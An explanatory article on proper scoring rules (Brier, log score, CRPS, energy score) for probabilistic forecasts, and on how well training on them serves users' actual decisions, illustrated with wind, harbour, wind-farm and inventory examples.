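# Training forecasts on general proper scores or on the quantities and decisions users care about

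## What are proper scores, and what do forecast users need?

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to every possible outcome instead of giving a single best guess. Weather services issue such forecasts for wind and rain, and electricity companies issue them for demand and output. To compare forecasts and train the models that produce them, forecasters use scoring rules, which are formulas that turn a forecast and the actual outcome into one number. A standard scoring rule may not reflect what the people using the forecasts care about.

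A weather model forecasts the wind at a coastal site for noon tomorrow. Five runs from slightly different starting points give speeds of 10, 13, 15, 18 and 26 metres per second (m/s). A resident wants to know how windy it will be. A harbour master closes the port for winds above 20 m/s and must decide tonight. A wind farm's operator must sell tomorrow noon's electricity today, before knowing how much the turbines will produce.

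The five speeds form an ensemble, a set of sample forecasts that represent a predictive distribution. If each member has equal weight, each speed has a probability of 0.2, and so does a wind above 20 m/s. A predictive distribution can also be a formula, such as a normal curve with a stated mean and spread. Real ensembles are larger. AIFS ENS, the machine-learned ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, has 51 forecasts (ECMWF, 2025). Physics-based ensembles vary the starting state of the atmosphere and add random disturbances to the model. The AIFS ensemble also feeds random noise into a neural network (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS-CRPS*).

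### Scoring rules and honest reporting

A scoring rule S gives a number S(P, y) to a predictive distribution P once the outcome y has occurred. Lower is better here, as in most recent work. The standard account, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, first issued as a technical report, has the opposite sign; most people cite the journal version of 2007. Write S(P, Q) for the average score of the forecast P when outcomes really follow the distribution Q. The rule is proper if

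S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. A forecaster who believes Q then expects the best score from announcing Q, and under a strictly proper rule expects a worse one from announcing anything else. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier, in 1950, with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. They trace the first clear statement of the condition to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, better known for the programming language Lisp.

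Brier's score applies to an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0). For a forecast probability p it is (p − y)². Suppose the true chance of a wind above 20 m/s is 0.2. A forecaster who reports p gets (1 − p)² with probability 0.2 and p² with probability 0.8, which averages to

0.2(1 − p)² + 0.8p².

The honest report, p = 0.2, gives an average score of 0.16. Reporting 0.1 or 0.3 gives 0.17, reporting 0 gives 0.20, and reporting 0.5 gives 0.25. In general, the average score is 0.16 + (p − 0.2)². The first term is uncertainty that no report can remove, and the second is the penalty for misreporting. Gneiting and Raftery call these terms the entropy and the divergence of the score.

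A small change to a score can remove the incentive to forecast honestly. For a forecaster who believes the probability of danger is one in five, replacing the squared error with the absolute error |p − y| makes the expected score 0.2 + 0.6p. This is lowest at p = 0, so the forecaster scores best by forecasting no chance of danger. Gneiting and Raftery found a similar fault in a criterion that statisticians were using to choose between models. It adds the variance of the forecast to the squared error of its mean, so a forecaster can always improve the expected score by giving a single number with no uncertainty. Without the variance term, the score is proper but not strictly proper, because every distribution with the right mean gets the same expected score, however wrong its spread.

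Their main theorem shows that there are infinitely many strictly proper scores. For a yes-or-no event with true probability q, the lowest achievable average Brier score is q(1 − q), which forms a dome when plotted against q. The average score of any fixed report p is a straight line in q, and propriety means that this line touches the dome at q = p and never goes below it. For instance, the report p = 0.5 has an average score of 0.25 at every q, which equals the dome's height at q = 0.5 and is 0.09 above it at q = 0.2. Any dome with no straight segments yields a strictly proper score in this way.

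### Scores for whole distributions

The logarithmic score, or log score, is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability, or for a continuous quantity the probability density, that the forecast gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.2 for the gale scores 1.61 if the gale comes and 0.22 if it does not. A forecast of zero followed by the gale scores infinity. Minimising the log score over past data is the same as maximum likelihood, the most common way of fitting a statistical model. For a continuous quantity, the score depends only on the density at the outcome, so probability placed on nearby values does not improve it. It also requires a density, which a raw ensemble does not have.

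The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids both difficulties. Write F(x) for the forecast probability of a value at or below x. Then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 for every threshold x at or above the outcome and 0 below it. This is the Brier score for the event "at or below x", summed over all thresholds. Suppose the wind at noon turns out to be 17 m/s. The five-member forecast then scores 1.64:

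| Thresholds (m/s) | Forecast F | Observed step | Squared gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 13 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 × 3 = 0.12 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 × 2 = 0.32 |
| 15 to 17 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 × 2 = 0.72 |
| 17 to 18 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 × 1 = 0.16 |
| 18 to 26 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 × 8 = 0.32 |

For an ensemble of M members x₁, …, x_M there is a shorter route to the same number:

CRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

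The first term is the average distance of the members from the outcome, here (7 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 9)/5 = 4.6. The second is half the average distance between members, here 2.96. The difference is again 1.64 m/s. For a forecast of one certain value, the formula reduces to the absolute error, so a forecaster who had named only the ensemble mean, 16.4 m/s, would have scored 0.6, better than the ensemble that day. But propriety concerns average scores, and if the five speeds really are equally likely, issuing the whole ensemble gives an average score of 2.96, compared with 4.48 for naming 16.4 m/s.

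The CRPS of a small ensemble needs a correction, because five draws from a perfect distribution score worse than the distribution itself. The fair CRPS divides the second sum by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M², which lowers the score in the example to 0.9. *STIPP* (2026), a study of forecast correction over the French Alps, uses the fair CRPS to estimate the score that an infinitely large ensemble would get.

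The energy score extends the CRPS to several quantities at once, such as the wind at ten sites:

ES(P, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

Here y is the list of observed values, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and ‖ ‖ is straight-line distance. The energy score is strictly proper for the joint distribution, which describes all the quantities together, including their dependence. As *STIPP* points out, the CRPS applied to each site separately does not depend on the correlation between sites.

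Any of these scores can serve as a training loss. The modeller picks the parameters that give the lowest average score over many past cases. The first machine-learned weather models instead minimised the squared error of a single forecast. Lang and colleagues explain that this favours smooth, blurred maps, because a storm forecast in slightly the wrong place counts as an error twice, once where the model put it and once where it occurred. Their own model minimises a version of the CRPS on ensembles of just two or four members. They could not safely use the fair CRPS alone, because if every member but one equals the outcome, the remaining member adds the same amount to both terms and can take any value without changing the score. Their loss therefore mixes 95% fair CRPS with 5% ordinary CRPS.

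This approach has spread quickly. ECMWF made the model operational in July 2025 and reports that NVIDIA and Google DeepMind have adopted CRPS training for their own weather models. A second version of AIFS ENS, with a new multi-scale loss function, has run since 12 May 2026.

### Calibration and sharpness

A good score depends on calibration and sharpness. Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, when the forecast chance of a gale is 20%, a gale should occur on about one in five of those days. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration, and one of their simulations shows why calibration alone is too weak a test.

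In each of 10,000 rounds, the simulation drew μ from a standard normal distribution and then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the true distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes. The "unfocused" forecaster blends the true distribution with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. The fourth forecaster, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, assigns each forecast at random to one of three students, two of them biased in opposite directions and one too cautious.

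| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of that interval | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

All four look well calibrated on the usual coverage check, but the CRPS ranks them, and the log score ranks them in the same order. A harbour master who relied on a climatological forecast would close the port either always or never, because it gives the same gale probability every day.

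### What the three users do with the forecast

The farm's operator cares about wind speed only because it affects power. Power is a derived quantity, meaning one computed from the forecast variables, as are totals, maxima and threshold exceedances. Pinson (2013), in *Wind Energy*, describes the turbines of a Danish wind farm with a capacity of 21 megawatts (MW). They produce nothing below 4 m/s, rise steeply to full output at 16 m/s, stay there up to 25 m/s, and then shut down for safety. Suppose the five forecast speeds correspond to 9, 16, 20, 21 and 0 MW. The average output is then 13.2 MW. The output at the average speed of 16.4 m/s is 21 MW, almost 60% more, because a single speed does not show that the turbines might shut down. In practice, output also varies at the same wind speed. At a measured 10 m/s, Pinson shows outputs from 6 to 15 MW, mostly because wind direction and air density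 matter too.

How each user acts on these numbers depends on a decision cost c(a, y), the cost of taking action a when outcome y occurs. The Bayes act is the action with the lowest expected decision cost under a given predictive distribution. Regret is the extra expected cost of acting on the forecast instead of on the true distribution.

The resident's action is just a number to keep in mind. If the loss is the distance between that number and the actual wind speed, the Bayes act is the median, 15 m/s. If the loss is the squared distance, the Bayes act is the mean, 16.4 m/s. Either way, the resident needs only the centre of the distribution.

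The harbour master needs one probability, the chance of a gale. Suppose closing the port costs €30,000 and prevents all damage, while a gale with the port open costs €200,000. Closing is the better choice whenever the chance of a gale exceeds 30,000/200,000 = 0.15. ECMWF's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* gives this rule for any user who can pay to avoid a loss. If the true probability is 0.2, the port should close, because staying open has an expected cost of €40,000. A forecast of 0.1 would keep it open, with a regret (extra expected cost) of €10,000. A forecast of 0.4 is further from the truth and has a worse expected Brier score, but the port would still close, so the regret is zero.

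The farm needs a quantile, the level that its output stays below with a given probability. Under the market rules that Pinson describes, the farm loses money on every megawatt-hour by which it misses its offer, at one rate for a surplus and another for a shortfall. Raising the offer slightly saves the surplus rate whenever output exceeds it, and costs the shortfall rate whenever output falls below it. The two balance at the quantile whose level is

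surplus rate / (surplus rate + shortfall rate).

With rates of €10 and €30, the level is 0.25, and the Bayes act for the noon hour is to offer 9 megawatt-hours, which has an expected cost of €114. Offering the average output, 13.2 megawatt-hours, has an expected cost of €139. Offering 21 megawatt-hours, the output at the average wind speed, has an expected cost of €234, a regret of €120 if the ensemble is the true distribution.

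Different market rules would change what the farm needs. The rules above set two prices, so a deviation can never earn the farm money. Most European markets now settle deviations at one price, which rewards a farm whose error helps the grid, according to *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2025). Expected profit is then linear in the offer, so the best offer is the farm's whole capacity if the expected day-ahead price is above the expected balancing price, and nothing otherwise. The wind forecast doesn't affect that choice, but it matters again when the operator limits risk. With a cap on the expected squared deviation, the best offer is above or below the mean output by an amount set by the cap and the variance. In tests on an offshore farm and Belgian prices from the first half of 2024, the all-or-nothing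 offers were large enough to move the balancing price against the farm and lost money in the long run, while offers under a cap could earn much more than bidding the mean.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast*, distinguished the quality of forecasts, meaning how well they match observations, from their value, the benefit decision makers get from using them. A proper score measures quality. The resident, the harbour master and the farm each get value from a different feature of the same distribution. A model that reproduced the true distribution exactly would get all of these features right, but real models only approximate it, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. When does training on a good general score ensure good forecasts of the quantities and decisions users care about, and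 when is it worth training on something closer to those decisions?

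## Does a strictly proper score guarantee good forecasts of everything else?

It does, if the score is strictly proper for the joint distribution of all the variables and training reaches the lowest possible expected score. Let P be the forecast and Q the true distribution given the model's inputs. Strict propriety means that the excess expected score, S(P, Q) − S(Q, Q), is zero only when P = Q, so a forecast that reaches the minimum is the true distribution.

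When P = Q, any derived quantity, such as the total output of ten wind farms, has the same distribution under both, so its forecast is also right. For any decision cost c(a, y), each action has the same expected cost under P as under Q, so the forecast's Bayes act has the lowest expected cost in reality and the regret is zero. This holds for every strictly proper score and every cost, including costs nobody had thought of when the model was trained.

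A real model issues a different forecast for each input, such as today's weather. The score averaged over inputs is lowest only if the forecast is right for practically all of them, so the argument applies to each input separately. Gneiting and Raftery add that if some setting of a model's parameters gives the true distribution, the parameters with the best average score approach that setting as the sample grows. With the right model and unlimited data, every strictly proper score therefore leads to the same final forecast.

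### What breaks the guarantee

Actual training can fall short in several ways:

- A misspecified model cannot represent the true distribution whatever its parameters. A normal curve, for example, always gives some probability to negative demand.
- With too little data, the best average score goes to a distribution that fits the accidents of the sample.
- Optimisation may be incomplete. Modellers usually stop training a neural network when its score no longer improves noticeably, which does not show that the score is the lowest possible.
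- The score may depend on only part of the joint distribution, as the CRPS averaged over sites does, so a perfect result need not mean a correct regional total.
- The training target may differ from what users experience. Machine-learned weather models usually learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. It describes grid cells many kilometres wide, and a perfect forecast for the cell can still be wrong about the wind on the quay.

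More data and longer training reduce errors from small samples and incomplete optimisation, but not errors from a model of the wrong shape, a score that leaves out dependence, or the wrong target.

### How much can a small error cost?

Since no real forecast is perfect, users need to know what a nearly perfect one can cost them. Suppose that all costs lie in a range of width B. Write a_P for the Bayes act under the forecast, a_Q for the best action under the truth, and E_P and E_Q for averages under the two distributions. Then

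regret = E_Q c(a_P) − E_Q c(a_Q)

= [E_Q c(a_P) − E_P c(a_P)] + [E_P c(a_P) − E_P c(a_Q)] + [E_P c(a_Q) − E_Q c(a_Q)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because a_P is the cheapest action under P. Each outer bracket compares the expected cost of one fixed action under two distributions. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. It is also the amount of probability that one would have to move to turn P into Q. Moving it changes the expected cost by at most B per unit of probability, so each outer bracket is at most B × TV, and

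regret ≤ 2B × TV(P, Q).

The excess of the log score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, the average of log(q/p) under the truth, where q and p are the true and forecast probabilities or densities. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that TV is at most √(KL/2). Therefore

regret ≤ B√(2KL).

Xu (2020), in *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning*, derives bounds of this kind for general decision problems. By these bounds, as a forecaster's excess log score goes to zero, so does the regret of every decision with bounded losses.

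The bounds are loose for the harbour master's decision. The true chance of a gale was 0.2, the forecast was 0.1, and the port stayed open, which gave a regret of €10,000. Costs ranged from zero to €200,000, so the total variation bound is €40,000 and the log-score bound is about €60,000. Measuring the range separately for each action, as Xu does, lowers the first bound to €20,000, because closing the port always costs the same.

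Because of the square root, the bound also guarantees regret below 1% of B only when the excess log score is below 0.00005. This is harder to achieve for forecasts of many variables, since the excesses of independent variables add up. A thousand of them with an excess of 0.001 each have a joint excess of 1, and the bound then exceeds B, which is already the most anyone could lose. Nobody can calculate the excess from the average score on a test set alone, because that average also includes the uncertainty that no forecast could remove. Comparing two models shows which has the lower excess, but not how large either excess is.

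In *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, Bao and Takatsu (2024) proved that, for events with a finite number of possible outcomes, driving the excess score to zero guarantees that the error in the probabilities also goes to zero exactly when the score is strictly proper. They also proved that, for a broad class of strictly proper scores, the guaranteed bound on this error cannot shrink faster than the square root of the excess. For example, the excess Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared error of the probability, so halving the error requires cutting the excess to a quarter. The log score already achieves the square-root rate, so no score in the class improves on it by more than a constant factor.

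The log score has another advantage when the user's measure is unknown. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, showed that for yes-or-no events the log score's excess, multiplied by a constant, is an upper bound on the excess of every smooth, convex, strictly proper score that gives zero to a forecast that is certain and correct. A small excess on one of those other scores doesn't guarantee a small excess log score. If an event has a 1% chance and the forecast is zero, the excess Brier score is only 0.0001, while the excess log score is infinite. In exchange for this universality, they note, the log score's own excess converges more slowly.

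### The CRPS and decisions that depend on a threshold

The excess CRPS is ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx, where F and G are the forecast and true cumulative distributions. Suppose the true distribution puts a probability of 0.2 at 20.05 m/s and nothing else above 20 m/s. The forecast puts that probability at 19.95 m/s instead and is otherwise exact. The forecast probability of a gale is therefore zero, so the port stays open and the regret is again €10,000. But the two cumulative distributions differ by 0.2 over only 0.1 m/s, so the excess CRPS is 0.2² × 0.1 = 0.004 m/s. The perfect five-member forecast in the earlier example had an average CRPS of 2.96 m/s. Moving the two speeds closer together on either side of 20 m/s brings the excess arbitrarily close to zero without changing the regret. The log score of this forecast would be infinite whenever a gale occurred.

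Real wind distributions are smoother than this. If the true density never exceeds m, then G rises by at most m per unit of wind speed, while F never falls. An error of size δ at one threshold must therefore persist at neighbouring thresholds, and it adds at least δ³/(3m) to the CRPS. With m = 0.1 per m/s, a probability error of 0.2 adds at least 0.027 m/s. So for smooth distributions, a small enough excess CRPS guarantees an accurate gale probability, but the bound on the probability error shrinks only as the cube root of the excess.

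A small excess CRPS limits regret better when costs change gradually with the outcome. If one unit of outcome changes the cost by at most K, each outer bracket in the derivation is at most K ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx. Over a range of length L, this is at most K√(L × excess CRPS). For the wind farm described earlier, K is €30 per megawatt-hour and L is 21 megawatt-hours. A forecast of its output with an excess CRPS of 0.004 megawatt-hours would lead to a regret of at most 2 × 30 × √(21 × 0.004), or about €17. The same excess in a forecast of wind speed does not limit regret in this way, because near the turbines' shutdown speed a tiny error can change the output from full to zero.

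### An example with the wrong model

These bounds cover small errors, but a misspecified model can stay far from the truth however much data it has. Xu bounds the loss from fitting an exponential family (a type of model that includes the normal) by maximum likelihood and then acting on the result. One term in the bound shrinks as data accumulate, but the other does not, because it is proportional to the distance between the truth and the best-fitting member of the family.

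For example, a shop might have to order stock before it knows the demand. Demand follows an exponential distribution with mean 100, so small values are common and very large ones occur occasionally. A modeller with unlimited data fits a normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which minimises the log score. The fitted normal matches the true mean and standard deviation, both 100, and so gives negative demand a 16% chance.

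Let each unsold unit cost 1 and each unit of unmet demand cost s. As with the wind farm's offer, the best order is a quantile, here at the level s/(s + 1). If the shop orders a units, the expected shortage is 100e^(−a/100) and the expected surplus is a − 100 + 100e^(−a/100). The expected cost is therefore

a − 100 + 100(1 + s)e^(−a/100).

A stockist with a shortage cost of 4 needs the 80% quantile, which is 100 ln 5 = 161 units, at an expected cost of 160.9. The fitted normal gives 100 + 0.84 × 100 = 184 units, at an expected cost of 163.4, so using the wrong model raises this stockist's cost by only 1.6%. A stockist with a shortage cost of 49, perhaps a hospital pharmacy, needs the 98% quantile, which is 100 ln 50 = 391 units, at an expected cost of 391.2. The normal gives 305 units, which raises the expected cost by 13% to 441.3.

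The table adds three other normal distributions. One minimises the expected CRPS instead of the log score, one keeps the mean of 100 but is wide enough to give the second stockist the right order, and one is chosen to suit both stockists.

| Normal model | Mean | Deviation | Order, shortage cost 4 | Extra cost | Order, shortage cost 49 | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best log score | 100 | 100 | 184 | 1.6% | 305 | 13% |
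| Best CRPS | 85 | 79 | 151 | 0.3% | 246 | 47% |
| Widened for the second stockist | 100 | 142 | 219 | 9% | 391 | 0% |
| Chosen to suit both | 1 | 190 | 161 | 0% | 391 | 0% |

The log score and the CRPS are both strictly proper and would lead to the same forecast if the model were correct, but here they lead to different normals. The normal with the best CRPS works almost perfectly for the first stockist and very badly for the second, because it fits the bulk of the distribution well but the long upper tail poorly. Widening the normal removes the second stockist's loss but raises the first's to 9%.

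A model with two free parameters can match any two quantiles, as the normal in the last row does. But the normal in that row has a mean demand of 1 unit and gives negative demand a probability of almost one half. A third stockist, for whom shortage and surplus cost the same, would use it to order 1 unit instead of 69 and pay 43% too much. With the maximum-likelihood normal, the third stockist would pay 6% too much.

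The general bound is of little use in this case. The maximum-likelihood normal has an excess log score of 0.42, so if a contract capped each stockist's cost at B, the bound would limit regret to 0.92B. The cap alone already limits it to B.

### Which of two wrong forecasts is better?

A user may have to choose between existing forecasts rather than fit a model. The incurred cost c(a_P, y) can then serve as a score for the forecast P. This score is proper because, under the true distribution, no action has a lower expected cost than that distribution's Bayes act. It is usually not strictly proper, because different forecasts can lead to the same action. For example, gale probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 both lead the user to close the port, so they incur the same cost. A general proper score and the user's cost can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even though both are proper.

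Proper scores can even differ on which outcomes were bad for a forecast. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull, 2025) gives an example with a forecast that is uniform between 0 and 1. Its log score is zero for every outcome in that range, but its CRPS is 1/12 for an outcome in the middle and 1/3 for one at either end.

*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) shows that, given enough test cases, all proper scores rank two forecasts the same way if three conditions hold: both models are correct for the information they use, neither contains estimation error, and one forecaster has all the information the other has. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the score.

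One of Patton's simulations imitates daily stock returns, with changing volatility and a long left tail of large losses. One forecast is a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance estimated from the last 100 days. The other is the distribution of those 100 returns. The normal has the wrong shape, but the other forecast is noisier. Patton compared them on 10,000 simulated days using versions of the CRPS, all strictly proper, that give different weights to low and high returns. The normal scored better when the weights were equal, but the other forecast scored better when most of the weight was on large losses.

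The ranking of two correct models can also depend on the score if they use different information. In another of Patton's examples, one forecaster observes a signal that moves the outcome up or down by 1 with equal probability. A second observes only whether a crisis has struck, which happens 5% of the time and lowers the outcome by 5. Both forecast the mean and make the best possible use of what they know. The crisis forecaster does better on scores that put more weight on low values, and the other does better on scores that put more weight on high values, so neither is better for every user.

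The problem also appears in real forecasts, though the evidence is weaker. Patton compared one-year forecasts of US inflation from professional forecasters, a consumer survey and Federal Reserve staff, using data from 1982 to 2016. The Fed staff ranked first on squared error and the consumers last. The order changed on other scores that also reward an accurate mean but penalise errors in one direction more heavily. With at most 136 quarterly observations, none of the differences in average score was statistically significant. When Patton compared two individual professionals, one did better on every score tried, so the choice of score does not always change the ranking.

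Patton also shows how the choice of score changes a fitted model. Suppose the outcome equals the square of a predictor, plus noise, where the predictor has a mean and variance of 1, and the modeller fits a straight line. Squared error gives a slope of 2. Two other scores, which would also recover the true mean if the model could represent it, give slopes of 1 and 4. The line with slope 1 fits better where the predictor is low, and the line with slope 4 fits better where it is high. Patton concludes that whoever commissions a forecast should announce the exact score in advance, because asking for "the mean" or "the distribution" is not enough when the models are imperfect.

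### When does a good score mean calibrated probabilities?

An imperfect forecast is still useful if it is calibrated. A harbour master who knows only the forecast then can't do better than taking it at face value and closing the port whenever it is above 0.15. More information might lead to better decisions.

Training on a proper score does not always produce such calibration, although many practitioners expect it to. The user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library, states that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it directly minimises the log score. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which an event happens half of the time. A predictor x is spread evenly between −1 and 3 when the event happens, and between −3 and 1 when it does not. The true probability of the event is therefore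 0 for x below −1, one half for x between −1 and 1, and 1 for x above 1.

Logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these two steps. Minimising the log score gives a curve with a slope parameter of about 1.45. When this fitted curve forecasts 70%, the event happens half the time, and when it forecasts 90%, the event always happens. The same family of curves contains a perfectly calibrated forecast, a constant 50%, but its log score is worse. A harbour master using the fitted forecast could do better by relabelling its probabilities, for example by treating 70% as 50%.

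The general result depends on relabelling, which means applying a function to a forecast's stated probabilities. If a forecast is calibrated, relabelling cannot improve its expected score, because each stated probability already equals the true frequency for the cases that share it. If it is not calibrated, replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency improves any strictly proper score. A forecast is therefore perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling would improve its expected score, but a calibrated forecast can still be much worse than the best possible one.

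Błasiok and colleagues also proved a version for forecasts that are only nearly calibrated. They allow only gradual adjustments, in which similar probabilities receive similar corrections, and call the largest resulting improvement in the Brier score the post-processing gap. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, the largest average product of the forecast error (outcome minus probability) and a gradually varying function of the forecast with values between −1 and 1. The two quantities satisfy

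(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error.

For example, if the best gradual adjustment would improve the Brier score by 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar result holds for the log score when the adjustments are applied to the log-odds.

This explains why the type of model matters. A decision tree can set the probability at each leaf freely, so if training sets them optimally, relabelling cannot help. Logistic regression cannot change the shape of its curve, so it may be unable to represent a useful correction. A deep network can represent gradual corrections with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that good training usually makes such easy improvements already, which would explain why many recent networks are well calibrated without any correction. They offer this as a heuristic and do not prove it.

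The improvement must be absent on new data as well as on the training set. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers, which fitted small datasets almost perfectly, was poorly calibrated. No adjustment could noticeably improve their training scores, but a simple one would still have improved their scores on new images. A modeller can check for the same problem by fitting a gradual correction on one set of held-out cases and testing it on another. If the score improves noticeably, the probabilities were miscalibrated, and the correction is worth keeping.

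## Whose decisions does a general score stand for?

Proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently because each score averages the losses of many users, and the weights differ from score to score. For a yes-or-no event, a few lines of calculus show how much weight a score gives each type of user.

### From one user's costs to the Brier score

The harbour master is a cost-loss user, someone who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L. Such a user should protect whenever the probability of the event exceeds the ratio r = C/L. The harbour master's ratio is 0.15, while a user whose protection is very cheap relative to the loss might have a ratio of 0.02.

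To compare users with different sums at stake, divide each user's costs by L, then subtract what the user would have paid if they had known the outcome in advance. The remainder is the user's hindsight cost, S_r(p, y), where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| p above r, so the user protects | 0 | r |
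| p at or below r, so the user does not | 1 − r | 0 |

For the harbour master, an unnecessary closure has a hindsight cost of €30,000. Leaving the port open in a gale has a hindsight cost of €170,000, which is the €200,000 in damage minus the €30,000 that closing would have cost. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) call S_r an elementary score in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*.

Now imagine a population of users whose ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. They all have the same loss at stake and receive the same forecast p. If the event does not happen, the users with ratios below p have protected for nothing, and the average hindsight cost is

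∫₀ᵖ r dr = p²/2.

If it does happen, the users with ratios above p are unprotected, and the average is

∫ₚ¹ (1 − r) dr = (1 − p)²/2.

The Brier score is p² in the first case and (1 − p)² in the second, so

(p − y)² = 2 ∫₀¹ S_r(p, y) dr.

The Brier score is therefore twice the average hindsight cost of this population.

By the same reasoning, if the true probability is q, a forecast of p changes the decisions only of users whose ratio r lies between p and q, and each of them has a regret of |q − r| times the loss at stake. When the true chance of a gale is 0.2, a forecast of 0.1 harms users with ratios between 0.1 and 0.2, including the harbour master. A forecast of 0.4 instead harms users with ratios between 0.2 and 0.4. There are twice as many of them, so the expected Brier score is worse, but the harbour master is not harmed.

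Few real groups of users are spread so evenly. For half of the imagined users, avoiding the loss would cost more than half as much as the loss itself. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) points out that the score gives a 90% threshold the same weight as a 5% threshold, regardless of which one a particular user acts on.

### From the Brier score to the CRPS

The CRPS adds up the Brier score over all thresholds x. The forecast probability of exceeding x is 1 − F(x), so

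CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ ∫₀¹ S_r(1 − F(x), 1{y > x}) dr dx.

Each imagined user now has a threshold as well as a ratio, and the users are spread evenly over both. The harbour master has a threshold of 20 m/s and a ratio of 0.15. Someone who worries about winds above 5 m/s counts just as much.

The five-member wind forecast had a CRPS of 1.64 m/s on the day when the wind reached 17 m/s. If the users' thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 50 m/s and each user had €1 at stake, their average hindsight cost that day would be 1.64/(2 × 50), or about 1.6 cents.

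Ehm and colleagues show that the same double integral describes users who need quantiles. For example, many wind farms might use forecasts of their output and pay one rate for a surplus and another for a shortfall. If the two rates add up to €1 for every farm, and the farms' best quantile levels are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the CRPS is twice the farms' average cost.

Training on the CRPS therefore optimises forecasts for this imagined population, whether or not it resembles the real users. The population includes nobody whose decision depends on several sites at once. It also matters for comparing weather centres, since ECMWF uses a skill score based on the CRPS in several of its headline measures.

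### Other scores and other populations

Other scores for yes-or-no events differ only in how they weight the ratios. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, is the standard source for this result. Apart from terms that do not depend on the forecast, every sufficiently regular proper score has the form

S(p, y) = ∫₀¹ S_r(p, y) w(r) dr,

where the weights w(r) are never negative and may be concentrated on a few ratios. Conversely, every such mixture is proper. It is strictly proper if every interval of ratios has some weight, because any error in the probability then harms someone who counts.

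The Brier score gives every ratio a weight of 2. The log score gives a ratio r a weight of 1/(r(1 − r)), which is 4 at 0.5, about 8 at the harbour master's 0.15 and about 101 at 0.01. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes this as an even spread over the log-odds of the ratio. Under the log score, users with ratios between 1% and 10% have slightly more total weight than those between 25% and 75%. Under the Brier score, they have less than a fifth as much weight as that middle group. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that the log score's weights have no finite total. The log score therefore gives an infinite penalty when an event happens after a forecast of zero, because that forecast left users with ratios arbitrarily close to zero unprotected, and their combined weight is infinite.

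Scores for forecasts of an average can be interpreted similarly. Ehm and colleagues describe an investor who can pay a fixed price for an uncertain future revenue and does so if the forecast mean is above the price. The squared error is twice the investor's hindsight cost, added up over all prices. The scores that changed Patton's ranking of inflation forecasts put more weight on high or low prices. For events with three or more possible outcomes, however, Ehm and colleagues conclude from older results in convex analysis that no comparably simple family of elementary decisions exists.

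### A user's own cost is a proper score

A user who knows their decision cost does not need an imagined population. The decision loss, c(a_P, y), is the cost that they incur by taking the forecast's Bayes act a_P. This cost is a proper score, as explained earlier, and *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives the formal proof. Write S(P, y) = c(a_P, y). Then for any forecast P and true distribution Q,

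S(P, Q) = E_Q c(a_P, y)

≥ E_Q c(a_Q, y) = S(Q, Q),

because a_Q is by definition the action with the lowest expected cost under Q.

The score is usually not strictly proper, because many forecasts lead to the same action. For a yes-or-no event, the dome that describes a cost-loss user's score has two straight sides, one for each action, which meet at r. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) prove that any dome made of a finite number of straight pieces corresponds to a user with one action per piece. Averaging the domes of users with every possible ratio smooths out the corners and gives the curved dome of the Brier score.

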